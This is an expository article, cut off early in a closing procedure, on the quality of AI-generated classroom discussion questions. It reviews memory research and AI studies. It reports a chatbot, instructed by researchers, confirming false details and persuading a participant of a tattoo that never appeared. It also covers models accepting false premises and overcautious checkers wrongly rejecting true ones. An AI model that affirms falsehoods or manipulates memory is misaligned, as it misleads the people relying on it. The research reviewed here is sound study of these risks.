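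A question's grammar can also mislead students. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that people pay less attention to information that a sentence takes for granted, which makes them more likely to accept doubtful claims. In the 1981 experiments that Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, people missed about 52% of the errors in questions, but only about 27% when the researchers turned the questions into statements, put the wrong name first and asked whether each one was true.

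An error that students miss can also affect their later answers. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked errors in questions were more likely to use those errors to answer later general-knowledge questions, even if they already knew the correct facts.

People in that study caught errors more often when the errors were more common. So as models write questions with fewer mistakes, teachers and students may get worse at spotting the mistakes that remain.

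### How a question can change what people remember

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, though the video showed no barn. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

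A question can also distort students' memory of a number. Loftus showed 40 students a film in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class, then asked some of them whether the leader of the "four" demonstrators was male and asked the others about the leader of the "twelve" demonstrators. A week later, students who had read "four" remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators, and those who had read "twelve" remembered an average of 8.85.

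To test whether people had simply remembered that somebody mentioned a barn, Loftus showed another 150 students a film and asked some of them directly about things that weren't in it, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Others were asked questions that presupposed those things, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. A third group got neither kind of question. Presupposing the missing things had a larger effect than mentioning them. A week later, averaged over five such items, 29% of students reported seeing them after false presuppositions, compared with 16% after direct questions and 8% in the third group.

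Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that a person or an AI can change a memory by slipping a falsehood into a question that seems to be about something else. She still thinks this is one of the most effective ways to do it.

Her participants couldn't watch the films again, but a student can usually reopen the book. A false premise is therefore probably less harmful in a class where students have the text and use it. Even in the barn experiment, more than 80% of the people who were asked the question with the false premise didn't report seeing a barn.

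#### When a chatbot confirms the mistake

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent video of a store robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. Three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

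The first group answered a written survey, and the second answered a chatbot that only read out the questions. The third used a chatbot that also commented on each answer, using GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to say that an answer fit the evidence when people accepted a false detail, and that it didn't fit when they rejected one. The fourth group answered no questions before the memory test.

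| Group | False details remembered (out of 5) | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 comments | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The widely repeated figure of 36.4% comes from the last group's first score. It is the average share of the false details that people remembered (1.82 out of 5), not the share of people the chatbot misled.

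The two groups that received no comments didn't differ significantly, so putting a question in a chat window seems to matter little by itself. The chatbot's comments made more difference. One participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that the tattoo might have been easy to miss, and the participant later reported seeing one.

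The group that had answered no questions remembered almost twice as many false details a week later. This may be because the first memory test itself included questions about those details, much like Loftus's direct question about the bus.

The experiment in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) is closer to schoolwork, because its 180 participants read an article. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the details. Each person read about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. There were five groups of 36 people, one of which got no AI. People in the other four either read an AI summary or discussed the article with GPT-4o, and in half of these groups the AI mixed false details with true ones.

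People who talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false details and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which Hedrih says could have been due to chance. A conversation may therefore be riskier than a handout, but the test came right afterwards, and the false details could appear anywhere in the chatbot's messages, not only in its questions.

The researchers planted the false details in both experiments. The results show what effects misleading questions and conversations can have, but not how often a model misleads people without being told to.

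For a teacher, the comments in the robbery experiment are the most worrying part. A chatbot would accidentally do something similar if it asked about the breakdown of norms in Chapter 1 and then praised the student's explanation. So would a teacher who marked answers against a generated answer key.

Correcting the mistake afterwards helps, but some students may still believe it. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) gave some of their 373 participants misinformation about a video, and later told some of them what had really happened in the experiment. In interviews about a week after the test, some still believed the misinformation.

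### Questions that contain their own answers

A leading question can damage a discussion even if nothing in it is false. Kay gives an example from a discussion of Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*, in which Bigger Thomas, a young Black man from a poor part of Chicago, kills a white woman. ChatGPT generated a question about how the setting contributes to his mindset and actions, which is a reasonable start. It then added an instruction to analyze the influence of "poverty, lack of opportunities, and social inequality" on him.

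Kay asks what happens if students want to say something that isn't on the question's list, and they might well want to. The list omits fear, although "Fear" is the title of the novel's first part, and it omits racism unless students include it under "social inequality". Students could also argue that Bigger makes choices that his circumstances don't fully explain. If they follow the list, they can divide its items among themselves instead of arguing.

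Lists influence people's answers even when the question is about their own lives. In a study that Loftus describes, 40 people said how many other headache products they had tried. They reported an average of 3.3 when the question suggested "1? 2? 3?" and 5.2 when it suggested "1? 5? 10?". They could give any number, but they seem to have inferred from the examples what a normal answer was. The list about Bigger probably works the same way, by suggesting that a normal answer names a social condition.

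### One-sided questions about disputed matters

The question "How has social media harmed teenagers?" assumes that it has, which is surely true for some of them. But a student who thinks the benefits are greater has to challenge the question before answering it, and few 14-year-olds will do that in front of a teacher. The class may then spend half an hour on harms and conclude that everyone agrees.

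Small changes in wording can push people toward a particular answer. In an experiment by Harris that Loftus describes, people guessed an average height of 79 inches when asked how tall a basketball player was, and 69 inches when asked how short he was. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed people films of car accidents and found that they gave higher speed estimates when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other than when they "hit" each other. A week later, people who had read "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, though there was none. Whether a history question says a government "crushed" or "ended" a protest may have a similar effect. But "crushed" is sometimes the accurate word, so framing can't be checked with a list of forbidden verbs.

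Some evidence suggests that AI teaching tools produce slanted material, but it is thin. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, assessed four sets of teacher tools, from Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the risk as moderate. Its overview, *AI Teacher Assistants*, warns that the tools can present "single-sided viewpoints as fact" and can act as "invisible influencers" on what students learn. It mentions discussion questions as one way this could happen, but also lists writing them among the routine tasks the tools do well when teachers use them carefully.

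These two judgments are compatible, but the overview gives no rate of slanted questions and no comparison with teachers' questions. The most specific bias in the assessment concerned student behavior plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reported that the tools treated students differently by race when writing these plans. That is a serious problem and a reason to check other generated material for bias, but it doesn't show that the discussion questions were biased.

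A better test would be to have several models write questions on the same disputed topics, then ask people with opposing views whether each question leaves room for their position. Questions that pass individually might still fail as a set. For instance, if four out of five are about the drawbacks of immigration, students will probably notice which side is supposed to have more to say.

### Questions with no sensible answer

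Kay's other example from *Native Son* is a question about what Bigger's ties to his mother and siblings add to the "dynamics within the Thomas household". Kay pointed out that this amounts to asking how Bigger's family relationships contribute to his family relationships.

This fault is worse than shallowness, because a shallow question at least has an answer, but it is less likely than a false premise to leave students with a wrong belief. Some students will charitably read the question as "What is Bigger's family like?" and write a decent description. Others will assume that a question containing the word "dynamics" must make sense and that they have missed something. If they get good marks for answers that avoid the problem, they learn that sounding academic is enough.

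### What happens when a student asks another chatbot?

A student who finds a question confusing may paste it into a chatbot. If the chatbot writes three fluent paragraphs on the breakdown of norms in Chapter 1, the question and the answer seem to agree, although both may have been written without using the chapter.

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested how often models accept a false presupposition. They asked questions in German about political parties, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro, which the party didn't want. GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41.4% of its answers, rejected it in 38.1%, and was unclear in the rest. Two small open models rejected false claims less often, Llama 3 8B in 20.7% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 10.4%.

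Lack of knowledge explained only part of the problem. The researchers also asked directly what each party's position was. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly all six times, it rejected the corresponding false claim on all three attempts only about 53% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may imitate the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. GPT-4o was also more likely to correct false claims about the far-right AfD than about other parties, so a chatbot may check some premises more strictly than others.

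The same group tested cruder falsehoods in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), which asked about politicians who had supposedly performed at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o did much better than before, rejecting 84% of these premises, but the two small models did even worse, with Llama rejecting about 16% and Mistral only 2%. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unlikely premises, such as a magic show, and 74% of the likelier ones, such as a speech. People show the same pattern when they accept Moses and reject Nixon.

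Newer models vary widely in how often they reject nonsense questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reported results from early 2026 for 100 nonsense questions that looked legitimate because they used real technical terms from fields such as medicine, law and physics. Models clearly rejected between 2% (GPT-4o mini) and 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48%. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help, and it made the results worse for several model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, which is a weakness, but one grader is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

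Models can check every presupposition before they answer, but this can lead them to reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the methods that caught more false presuppositions also produced more objections to true ones, because the models tended to reject anything they couldn't confirm. For example, a weak checker might object to the question about the brewery workers who escaped cholera just because it found no source that mentions a brewery.

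In a sample of 100 real questions from chatbot users, about 13 had a false presupposition. Because most presuppositions are true, a model that rejects even a minority of the true ones can make more wrongful objections than correct ones. On trivia questions, Gemini 3 Flash did best when it could search the web, correctly identifying about 94% of false presuppositions and 76% of true ones. If each of 100 questions had one presupposition, and 13 of these were false, the model would rightly object to about 12 questions and wrongly object to about 21. On questions about cancer, also with web search, it accepted only 31% of the true presuppositions.

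When the researchers weighted the results by how often false presuppositions occurred in practice, letting the model answer without any special check worked best overall. A chatbot's objection to a question is therefore a reason to check the book, not proof that the teacher made a mistake. However, this overall result doesn't help a student whose question is one of the faulty ones.

None of these tests used discussion questions about a reading, and a chatbot given the chapter might do much better than one relying only on its training.

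### Can a faulty question still be useful?

People wrote leading questions long before computers generated them. Loftus and her colleagues wrote theirs on purpose, and Kay says that student-teachers often guide students too much by accident, though he thought ChatGPT did it "a lot". Nobody seems to have counted how often teachers and current models make these mistakes with the same readings, so it would be unfair to assume that the models are worse. However, teachers have usually just read the chapter when they write a question about it, and they may not have when they generate one.

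Hints can also help beginners. A student who has never written about a novel may have no idea how to start on "Why does Bigger act as he does?", and a list of social conditions gives them something to look for. Step-by-step guidance helped people with the coin-weighing puzzle, perhaps for the same reason. But ChatGPT's list is a problem because it looks complete. A teacher could keep it and ask, "Which of these explains Bigger best, and what is missing from the list?" Students who need the hint would still get it, and the others could add to the list.

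Students can learn from a false premise if they notice it. In the experiments in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, people watched slide shows and then read accounts that contained false details. The false details generally made their memory worse, but when people noticed a discrepancy and remembered it later, they recognized the original detail better than they otherwise would have.

A general warning probably isn't enough to make students notice a false premise, since Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants were warned and still accepted about half of the faulty questions. Telling students exactly which claim to doubt would be safer. A teacher who likes the *Lord of the Flies* question could present its premise openly: "Someone says that social norms have already broken down by the end of Chapter 1. Find one moment that supports this and one that doesn't." Students could cite Jack's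 knife in the tree as evidence for the claim and the piglet he can't kill as evidence against it.

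## How well do teachers judge generated questions?

Teachers approve most generated questions, but they often disagree about which ones. Their disagreement matters because one teacher, usually in a hurry, is often the only person who checks a question before students see it. In the main study, teachers were willing to use about 94% of the questions they thought students could answer. When a second teacher rated some of the same questions, the two agreed only 57% of the time on whether to use a question.

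### What teachers thought of 300 physics questions

Uçar and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for questions on 30 physics texts for students aged 12 to 16. Ten texts were in Basque, ten in Spanish and ten in English, all languages of instruction in Spain's Basque Country. Each model wrote five questions per text, for a total of 300.

All the requests were meant to produce higher-order questions. Three named a Bloom level (analyze, evaluate or create). Another used claim-evidence-reasoning, a framework from science teaching in which students state a claim, give evidence for it and explain how the evidence supports it. The last was for divergent questions, which have several possible answers.

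Three science teachers each rated 100 questions. They first judged whether students could answer a question from the text or from prior knowledge. If so, they also rated its relevance and Bloom level and said whether they would use it.

The teachers thought students could answer about 77% of the questions. They considered about three-quarters of these answerable questions completely relevant to the text and another fifth moderately relevant. (The paper's text gives almost 96% as completely relevant, but its table shows that this figure includes the moderately relevant ones.) The teachers would use 58% of the answerable questions unchanged and another 36% with changes.

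The 94% figure is lower when all the questions the models wrote are counted. The teachers would use about 72% of them, and about 45% without changes. Only 117 of the 300 (39%) were both answerable and higher-order.

| Request | Share the teachers labeled higher-order | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent questions | 70% | Evaluate |
| Evaluate | 65% | Evaluate |
| Create | 53% | Create |
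| Claim-evidence-reasoning | 42% | Understand |
| Analyze | 38% | Understand |

Each request produced only 60 questions, so small differences in this table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is probably real. Teachers most often labeled the questions from "analyze" requests as "understand".

The divergent questions are the closest to discussion questions. One asks what astronomy would be like today if nobody had invented the telescope, which students could argue about using what they know about telescopes. Another asks them to imagine being astronauts who have found a new kind of galaxy, and to describe it and how it might have formed. This question is open, but each student can invent a different galaxy and have no reason to dispute anyone else's.

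Some of the higher-order labels are also doubtful. One question labeled higher-order asked which unit people use to measure the size of the universe and why. The researchers found that seven of eight Spanish claim-evidence-reasoning questions labeled higher-order required students to retrieve information directly from the text.

The models did worst in Basque, probably because they had much less Basque text to learn from. Teachers thought students could answer 84% of the English questions, 83% of the Spanish ones and 64% of the Basque ones. Of the answerable questions, they labeled 65% as higher-order in English, 43% in Spanish and 41% in Basque.

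But of the Basque questions that passed the first check, the teachers would use 72% of Llama's and 59% of GPT-4's unchanged, compared with about half of each model's Spanish questions. The researchers, however, found language mistakes in most of the higher-order Basque questions. The teachers may have missed these mistakes or thought that a physics question with a misplaced word was still usable. Only three teachers did the main ratings, so one generous teacher could also have raised these percentages.

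Uçar and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Elkins and others in which teachers rated 612 questions from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The teachers thought the questions were mostly relevant, grammatical and answerable, and the researchers considered the model most useful for lower-order questions. The study is now of interest mainly because it shows that teachers' approval was already high when models were much weaker.

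### When two teachers rate the same question

A fourth teacher rated 90 of the 300 questions again, 30 in each language. Counting how often the two sets of ratings match is simple but can be misleading, because two teachers who approve almost every question will usually agree, even if their ratings don't depend on what the questions say.

Suppose two teachers each approve 90 out of 100 questions. They both approve 82, both reject 2 and disagree about the other 16, so they agree 84% of the time. If they had each approved 90% at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for shared approvals plus 0.1 × 0.1 for shared rejections). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

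(0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each teacher had approved only 50 questions, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when ratings are this lopsided. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 for the first example. Kappa is still informative here because each teacher rejected ten questions, but only two were the same. If a colleague relied on one of them to remove the bad questions, the ones removed would depend largely on which teacher it was.

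The physics ratings had a similar problem.

| Judgment | Same rating | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can students answer it? | 74% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| How relevant is it? | 56% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Which Bloom level is it? | 36.5% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Would you use it? | 57% | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Judging by the percentages, both teachers thought students could answer 63 of the 90 questions and couldn't answer 4, and they disagreed about the other 23. So when one teacher thought students couldn't answer a question, the other usually thought they could.

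The two teachers chose the same Bloom level for 23 of the 63 questions that both considered answerable. Assigning levels at random, in the proportions found in the whole study, would have produced about 14 matches. The kappa of 0.38 makes their agreement look better because it is weighted, giving partial credit for near misses such as "analyze" and "evaluate". The finding that half the answerable questions were higher-order therefore depends on labels that a second teacher would often change.

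Teachers disagree with specialists about Bloom levels too. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small test in which two experienced teachers of health subjects matched an expert's labels for 45% and 63% of exam questions. After the teachers saw an AI's labels, about three-quarters of their final choices matched the AI's. But the AI had learned from the same expert's labels, apparently including those for these questions, so the study can't show whether the AI or the teachers had better judgment.

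One teacher's approval is therefore weak evidence that a question is good. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since a class that has just studied earthquakes can answer a question about seismic waves that another class couldn't. Teachers may also disagree about whether a question needs a small change. The ratings don't show how much of the disagreement was harmless. They also don't show whether the teachers wanted the questions for discussion, homework or a test, or whether they expected students to disagree about the answers.

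### What students and medical faculty thought

Every year, three teams of instructors in the University of Dayton's online teaching program each write a question for a discussion forum, and a group of students critiques and ranks the questions. In spring 2023, the organizers slipped in a fourth question written by ChatGPT, according to Dagnall's *ChatGPT vs. UD Faculty*.

ChatGPT came last, close behind third place, while the best faculty team won by a wide margin. The best faculty question therefore seems to have beaten the worst faculty question by more than the worst beat ChatGPT's. Dagnall doesn't say how many students voted, and one question from an early version of ChatGPT can't represent generated questions in general. The competition was also strong, because each faculty team was in a program that coaches instructors on this task. The students ranked the questions but didn't discuss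 them, so the winner may have sounded more interesting than it would have been to answer.

Medical faculty had mixed opinions of longer material. In *Using ChatGPT in the Development of Clinical Reasoning Cases* (Wong, Fayngersh and colleagues, 2024), five faculty members used an early version of ChatGPT to write 15 cases for first-year medical students about patients with chest pain, fever or joint pain. The framework they received included discussion questions for the end of each case. The faculty members reviewed their own cases, then one another's without knowing who had made them.

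One comment was that a case appeared to be "written by a clinician, not ChatGPT", while another was that there were "little to no details for students to discuss". Faculty also noticed contradictory findings, such as a possible diagnosis based on an exam result that wasn't in the case. They spent about 20 minutes per case instead of hours or days, but none managed to add the complexity they wanted. A reviewer thought discussion facilitators would need significant time to expand and edit one case. No students used the cases, so the faculty were predicting how they would work in class.

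A lack of detail is a serious problem for a discussion, even if the question at the end is good, because students can't argue about a diagnosis if the case contains only the evidence for the most obvious one. In all five chest pain cases, the first possible diagnosis listed was acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart conditions that includes heart attacks.

### Can a model check the questions?

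If teachers are busy and disagree with one another, people may want a second model to check the questions. The available studies suggest that it may approve too many or too few, although most of the models they tested are small or old.

In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) had eight small models judge the data science questions from Scaria and colleagues' study, which experts had already rated. Phi-4 mini approved no more than 3% of the questions in any batch. Mistral Small 3.2 approved between 60% and 100% of each batch, depending on the questions' source and the prompt used to write them.

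Mistral Small sometimes looked like an excellent judge because it approved nearly every question and so did the experts. Two careless teachers can appear to agree for the same reason. Mistral Small approved all of one batch of GPT-4's questions and matched the experts 96% of the time, because the experts had approved 96% of them. On questions that PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote in response to the same request, it approved 93% but matched the experts only 69% of the time. Researchers need to include plenty of bad questions to test whether a model can spot them.

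*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which some models wrote quiz questions, others answered them, and others scored the answers from 0 to 100. To test the scoring, the organizers scrambled words, swapped in the wrong questions or answers, or paired the questions and answers with unrelated texts. Most scores should then have dropped almost to zero.

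| Scoring model | Average on normal items | Averages in three tests with altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 33 to 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 55 to 59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 13 to 49 |

In one case, the question asked how genetically modified bacteria produce insulin, but the text was about a Czech political party's election committee. Models were supposed to answer only from the text, but one explained insulin production anyway, and Gemma gave its answer 95 out of 100. Some high scores were fair, because a few answers correctly said that the text didn't contain the information, but these answers probably don't explain why scores dropped so little.

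This suggests that a model could also give good marks to a fluent answer to a faulty discussion question, but it doesn't directly show how well models judge the questions themselves. The organizers also had GPT-4.1 mini rank sets of questions as best, middle or worst. When they checked a small sample by hand, they changed about half the rankings, mostly by one place, which is a big change with only three places. They also found the sets hard to compare, so their corrections may not be much more reliable than the model's rankings.

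The strongest current models may be far better at this. But Bloom labels are a poor first task to trust them with, since experts often disagreed with automatic labels in Wang and colleagues' study. A model could more usefully list a question's presuppositions for the teacher to check against the reading.

### Blind ratings of lesson materials

Roy, Poet and colleagues ran a more realistic test in England of what happens when teachers use AI (*ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, 2024). They randomly assigned 68 schools, with 259 science teachers of students aged about 11 to 13, either to use ChatGPT for lesson preparation or to avoid generative AI. In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others. Creating questions or quizzes was one of the most common uses of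 ChatGPT.

A panel of science teachers then ranked examples of both groups' materials without knowing how they were made, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in quality. This is encouraging, but Miller reports in *History with HAL 9000* that the panel had five teachers, who ranked 30 resources, 15 from each group. With samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

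The panel also saw the resources after teachers had checked and adapted them, so it was judging teachers working with ChatGPT (the free version, running GPT-3.5), not ChatGPT alone. Its judgments are therefore relevant to teachers who edit the output, but they provide little evidence about teachers who don't. The panel's criteria included scientific accuracy and whether activities would engage students, but none were specific to discussion.

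The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the study, concludes on its page *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* that teachers could save time without reducing the quality of their lessons. That goes further than the evidence, because the panel judged the materials and was told not to guess how teachers would deliver them.

### Do teachers overlook AI's mistakes?

The closest experiment is about grading. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and a list showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could find the right mark by counting.

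When teachers saw a mark that was too low, their own marks were about 1.4 points from the correct one if they thought a colleague had given the low mark, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for other differences, the AI label made the error an estimated 22% larger. When the mark they saw was too high, the label made no clear difference.

Teachers therefore trusted the AI somewhat too much in one situation, but they also left much of a colleague's mistake in place. Goulas and colleagues argue that people who miss such obvious errors are even less likely to notice subtle ones in generated teaching materials. That seems plausible, since discussion questions don't come with a list of which premises are correct. However, a teacher who knows a novel well may spot a false claim about it more easily than a wrong total, and this experiment didn't test that.

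Interviews give a more favorable picture. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a study by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson in which 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia talked about checking, changing and rejecting AI output. These teachers were experienced with AI and confident using it, so they may have been more careful than most. They also could report only the mistakes they had caught, and even Matthew Kay, who was looking for faults in ChatGPT's questions, missed some.

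### Leading a discussion with someone else's question

Even a good question may work less well for a teacher who didn't write it. A teacher who writes a question about a scene in *Antigone* has probably thought of two or three answers and noticed which lines support them, while one who picks the same question from a generated list may not have. When a student gives an unexpected answer, the teacher who wrote the question is more likely to have a good follow-up, and Nystrand's research suggests that such follow-ups matter a great deal.

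Miller asks whether teachers who use generated quizzes will be prepared to respond to students' answers. He points out that the same concern applies to other materials prepared by someone else. Teachers have led discussions with textbook questions for generations, and many have done it well.

Writing the question could even put a teacher at a disadvantage. Teachers who have just thought of a clever question often have a favorite answer, and they may steer the class toward it. A teacher who has no answer in mind might listen more carefully, provided they know the reading.

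One trial gives some reason to worry about teachers using AI to prepare classes, although it didn't examine discussions. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish schools, who used it mainly to prepare materials and exercises. Their students' interest in and enjoyment of the classes fell by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Average achievement didn't change, but achievement fell among students whose teachers had been less effective before the trial.

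These results could be because teachers spent less time thinking about their lessons or because the materials were dull. Sungu's own guess is closer to the second. In an interview for FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, he suggested that teachers lose their "personal voice" when they use generated materials, and that weaker teachers may be more likely to use the output unedited. The researchers didn't observe the classes or analyze the materials, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this assistant, not of AI in general.

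Researchers could test the effect of authorship without using AI. Pairs of teachers could each write a question about the same reading, then be randomly assigned to lead a discussion of their own question or their partner's. Each question would be used by both its author and another teacher, so a better discussion with the author couldn't be due to a better question. If authorship mattered, some teachers in a second round could spend ten minutes answering their partner's question before class, to see whether their discussions became as good as the author's.

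## How can a teacher get a better question from a model?

Researchers have tested two main ways to improve a generated question, which are to have a second model guide the first or to generate several questions and keep the best. Both seem to help somewhat, although nobody has tested either in a class discussion. A teacher can adapt both methods to an ordinary chatbot in a few minutes.

### One model drafts and another coaches

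In *Reflecting in the Reflection*, Holub, Ryymin and Alves (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write reflection questions in a five-step process, playing both a trainee teacher and the trainee's coach. Reflection questions are similar to discussion questions, but students can answer them alone.

1. A teacher supplies a topic and its key concepts, and can add the students' level and lesson materials.
2. The trainee writes one question and explains it in up to five sentences.
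3. The coach considers the question's clarity, depth, relevance, engagement and connections between ideas. It can't rewrite anything, so it replies with a single coaching question, such as "What assumptions are you making?"
4. The trainee revises the question and explains the changes.
5. The third and fourth steps repeat until the coach replies "Great question!"

The researchers tried this with a Czech teacher's materials on how the internet works, for students aged about 13 to 15. A larger GPT-4-class model compared the questions in pairs. A strong preference for the first method's question counted as 1, a mild one as 0.75, a mild preference for the other question as 0.25 and a strong one as 0. An average score above 0.5 means the first method did better, and 0.5 means a tie.

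Compared with a single request to GPT-4o-mini, coaching clearly improved relevance, with scores ranging from 0.60 to 0.92 depending on what information the models had. It usually improved depth too, but its scores for overall quality were only 0.50 to 0.60. When the models had just the topic and concepts, the single request produced much clearer questions, and coaching scored 0.20 on clarity.

Holub and colleagues also compared letting the coach decide when to stop with always running 5 or 10 rounds. These are the overall quality scores, where anything above 0.5 favors letting the coach decide.

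| Information supplied | Against 5 rounds | Against 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Level and materials | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Level only | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Materials only | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that letting the coach decide the number of rounds consistently beat fixing it at five or ten. Its scores support this for ten rounds, but in the comparison with five rounds, each method won twice. Each score compares only five questions with five others, so one unusually good or bad question could change it a lot.

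Ten rounds were too many. One dialogue began with a simple question about how decentralization affects the way data travels. By the end, students had to compare opinions, identify problems, suggest solutions, discuss the solutions' limitations, consider the effects on users and give real-world examples. The judging model rated this version as deeper, but it packs several tasks into one question, which is a familiar fault. In another dialogue, the two models stopped working on the question and began planning how to include quiet students.

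The study's main limitation is that a model, rather than teachers or students, judged the results. The model gave a high rating to a question about how decentralization affects data transmission and what data packets contribute. That's a reasonable question for a textbook chapter, but two students who understood the chapter would give much the same answer. A judge looking for questions that students would disagree about might have ranked the methods differently.

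### Generating eight questions and keeping three

The second method won a 2025 contest in which 13 teams built systems to write critical questions, which test whether an argument holds up. Each system read a short contribution to a debate and had to produce three questions about it. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which used GPT-4o both to write questions and to choose among them.

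First, GPT-4o wrote eight candidate questions, four without restrictions and four that had to draw on argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of argument with standard questions for testing them. For an argument from cause to effect, one standard question is whether the evidence shows only a correlation. In a second request, GPT-4o was told to act as a strict, skeptical judge and choose the best three. If several candidates made the same point, it was to treat that point as important and keep the best version.

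*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) explains how the questions were scored. Journalists who specialize in detecting misinformation had already labeled a large set of questions about the debates. They called a question useful if its answer could challenge one of the speaker's arguments. Software gave each new question the label of the most similar one in the set, and the organizers hand-labeled any question without a close match.

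The winning system scored 67.6, meaning 69 of its 102 questions were useful. The second-placed team scored 62.7 and the last 38.2. The organizers gave two models a single request, and those models scored 52.9 and 44.1. The winners used different models from the organizers, so the gaps between their scores don't show how much the winners' method helped. Several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the request.

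Favero and colleagues tested the selection step separately with small models. When a model chose three of the eight candidate questions, 59.3% of its choices were useful, compared with 55.9% for random choices. Perfect selection would have reached 93.5%, so the eight usually included enough useful questions, but the model often didn't choose them. Generating 12 or 16 candidates didn't help. A teacher who knows the reading might choose better than the small model did, although teachers disagree a good deal about which questions to use.

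"Useful" also had a narrow meaning in the contest. One question labeled useful was how a speaker defined "sufficient surpluses", which is a fair challenge to an economic argument but could leave a class with nothing to say. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), which introduced the labeled questions, leaves it to future research to test whether seeing such questions improves people's critical thinking.

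A later classroom study, *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), used the same method in a chatbot. In June and July 2026, the study randomly assigned 65 students at four Swiss secondary schools to use one of two chatbots while revising an essay. Both ran on a small open model, Ministral 3 8B. One chatbot, MAIKE, looked for weaknesses in the essay, generated eight questions about them and selected one to ask. The other followed a single set of tutoring instructions.

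About 56% of the messages students typed to MAIKE dealt with the argument itself, compared with 44% for the other chatbot. The difference is encouraging, but it wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and each student was talking to a chatbot rather than to classmates. MAIKE also tracked what each student seemed to understand and reviewed their revisions, so the study can't show how much the selected questions contributed.

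### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below combine these methods with fixes for the faults that mislead students. Researchers have tested parts of steps 2 and 3, though not in class discussions, and the rest is reasoned advice.

1. Decide what the discussion is for. A model can't tell from the reading whether the class needs to practice weighing evidence or to argue about a moral choice. (Reasoned advice.)

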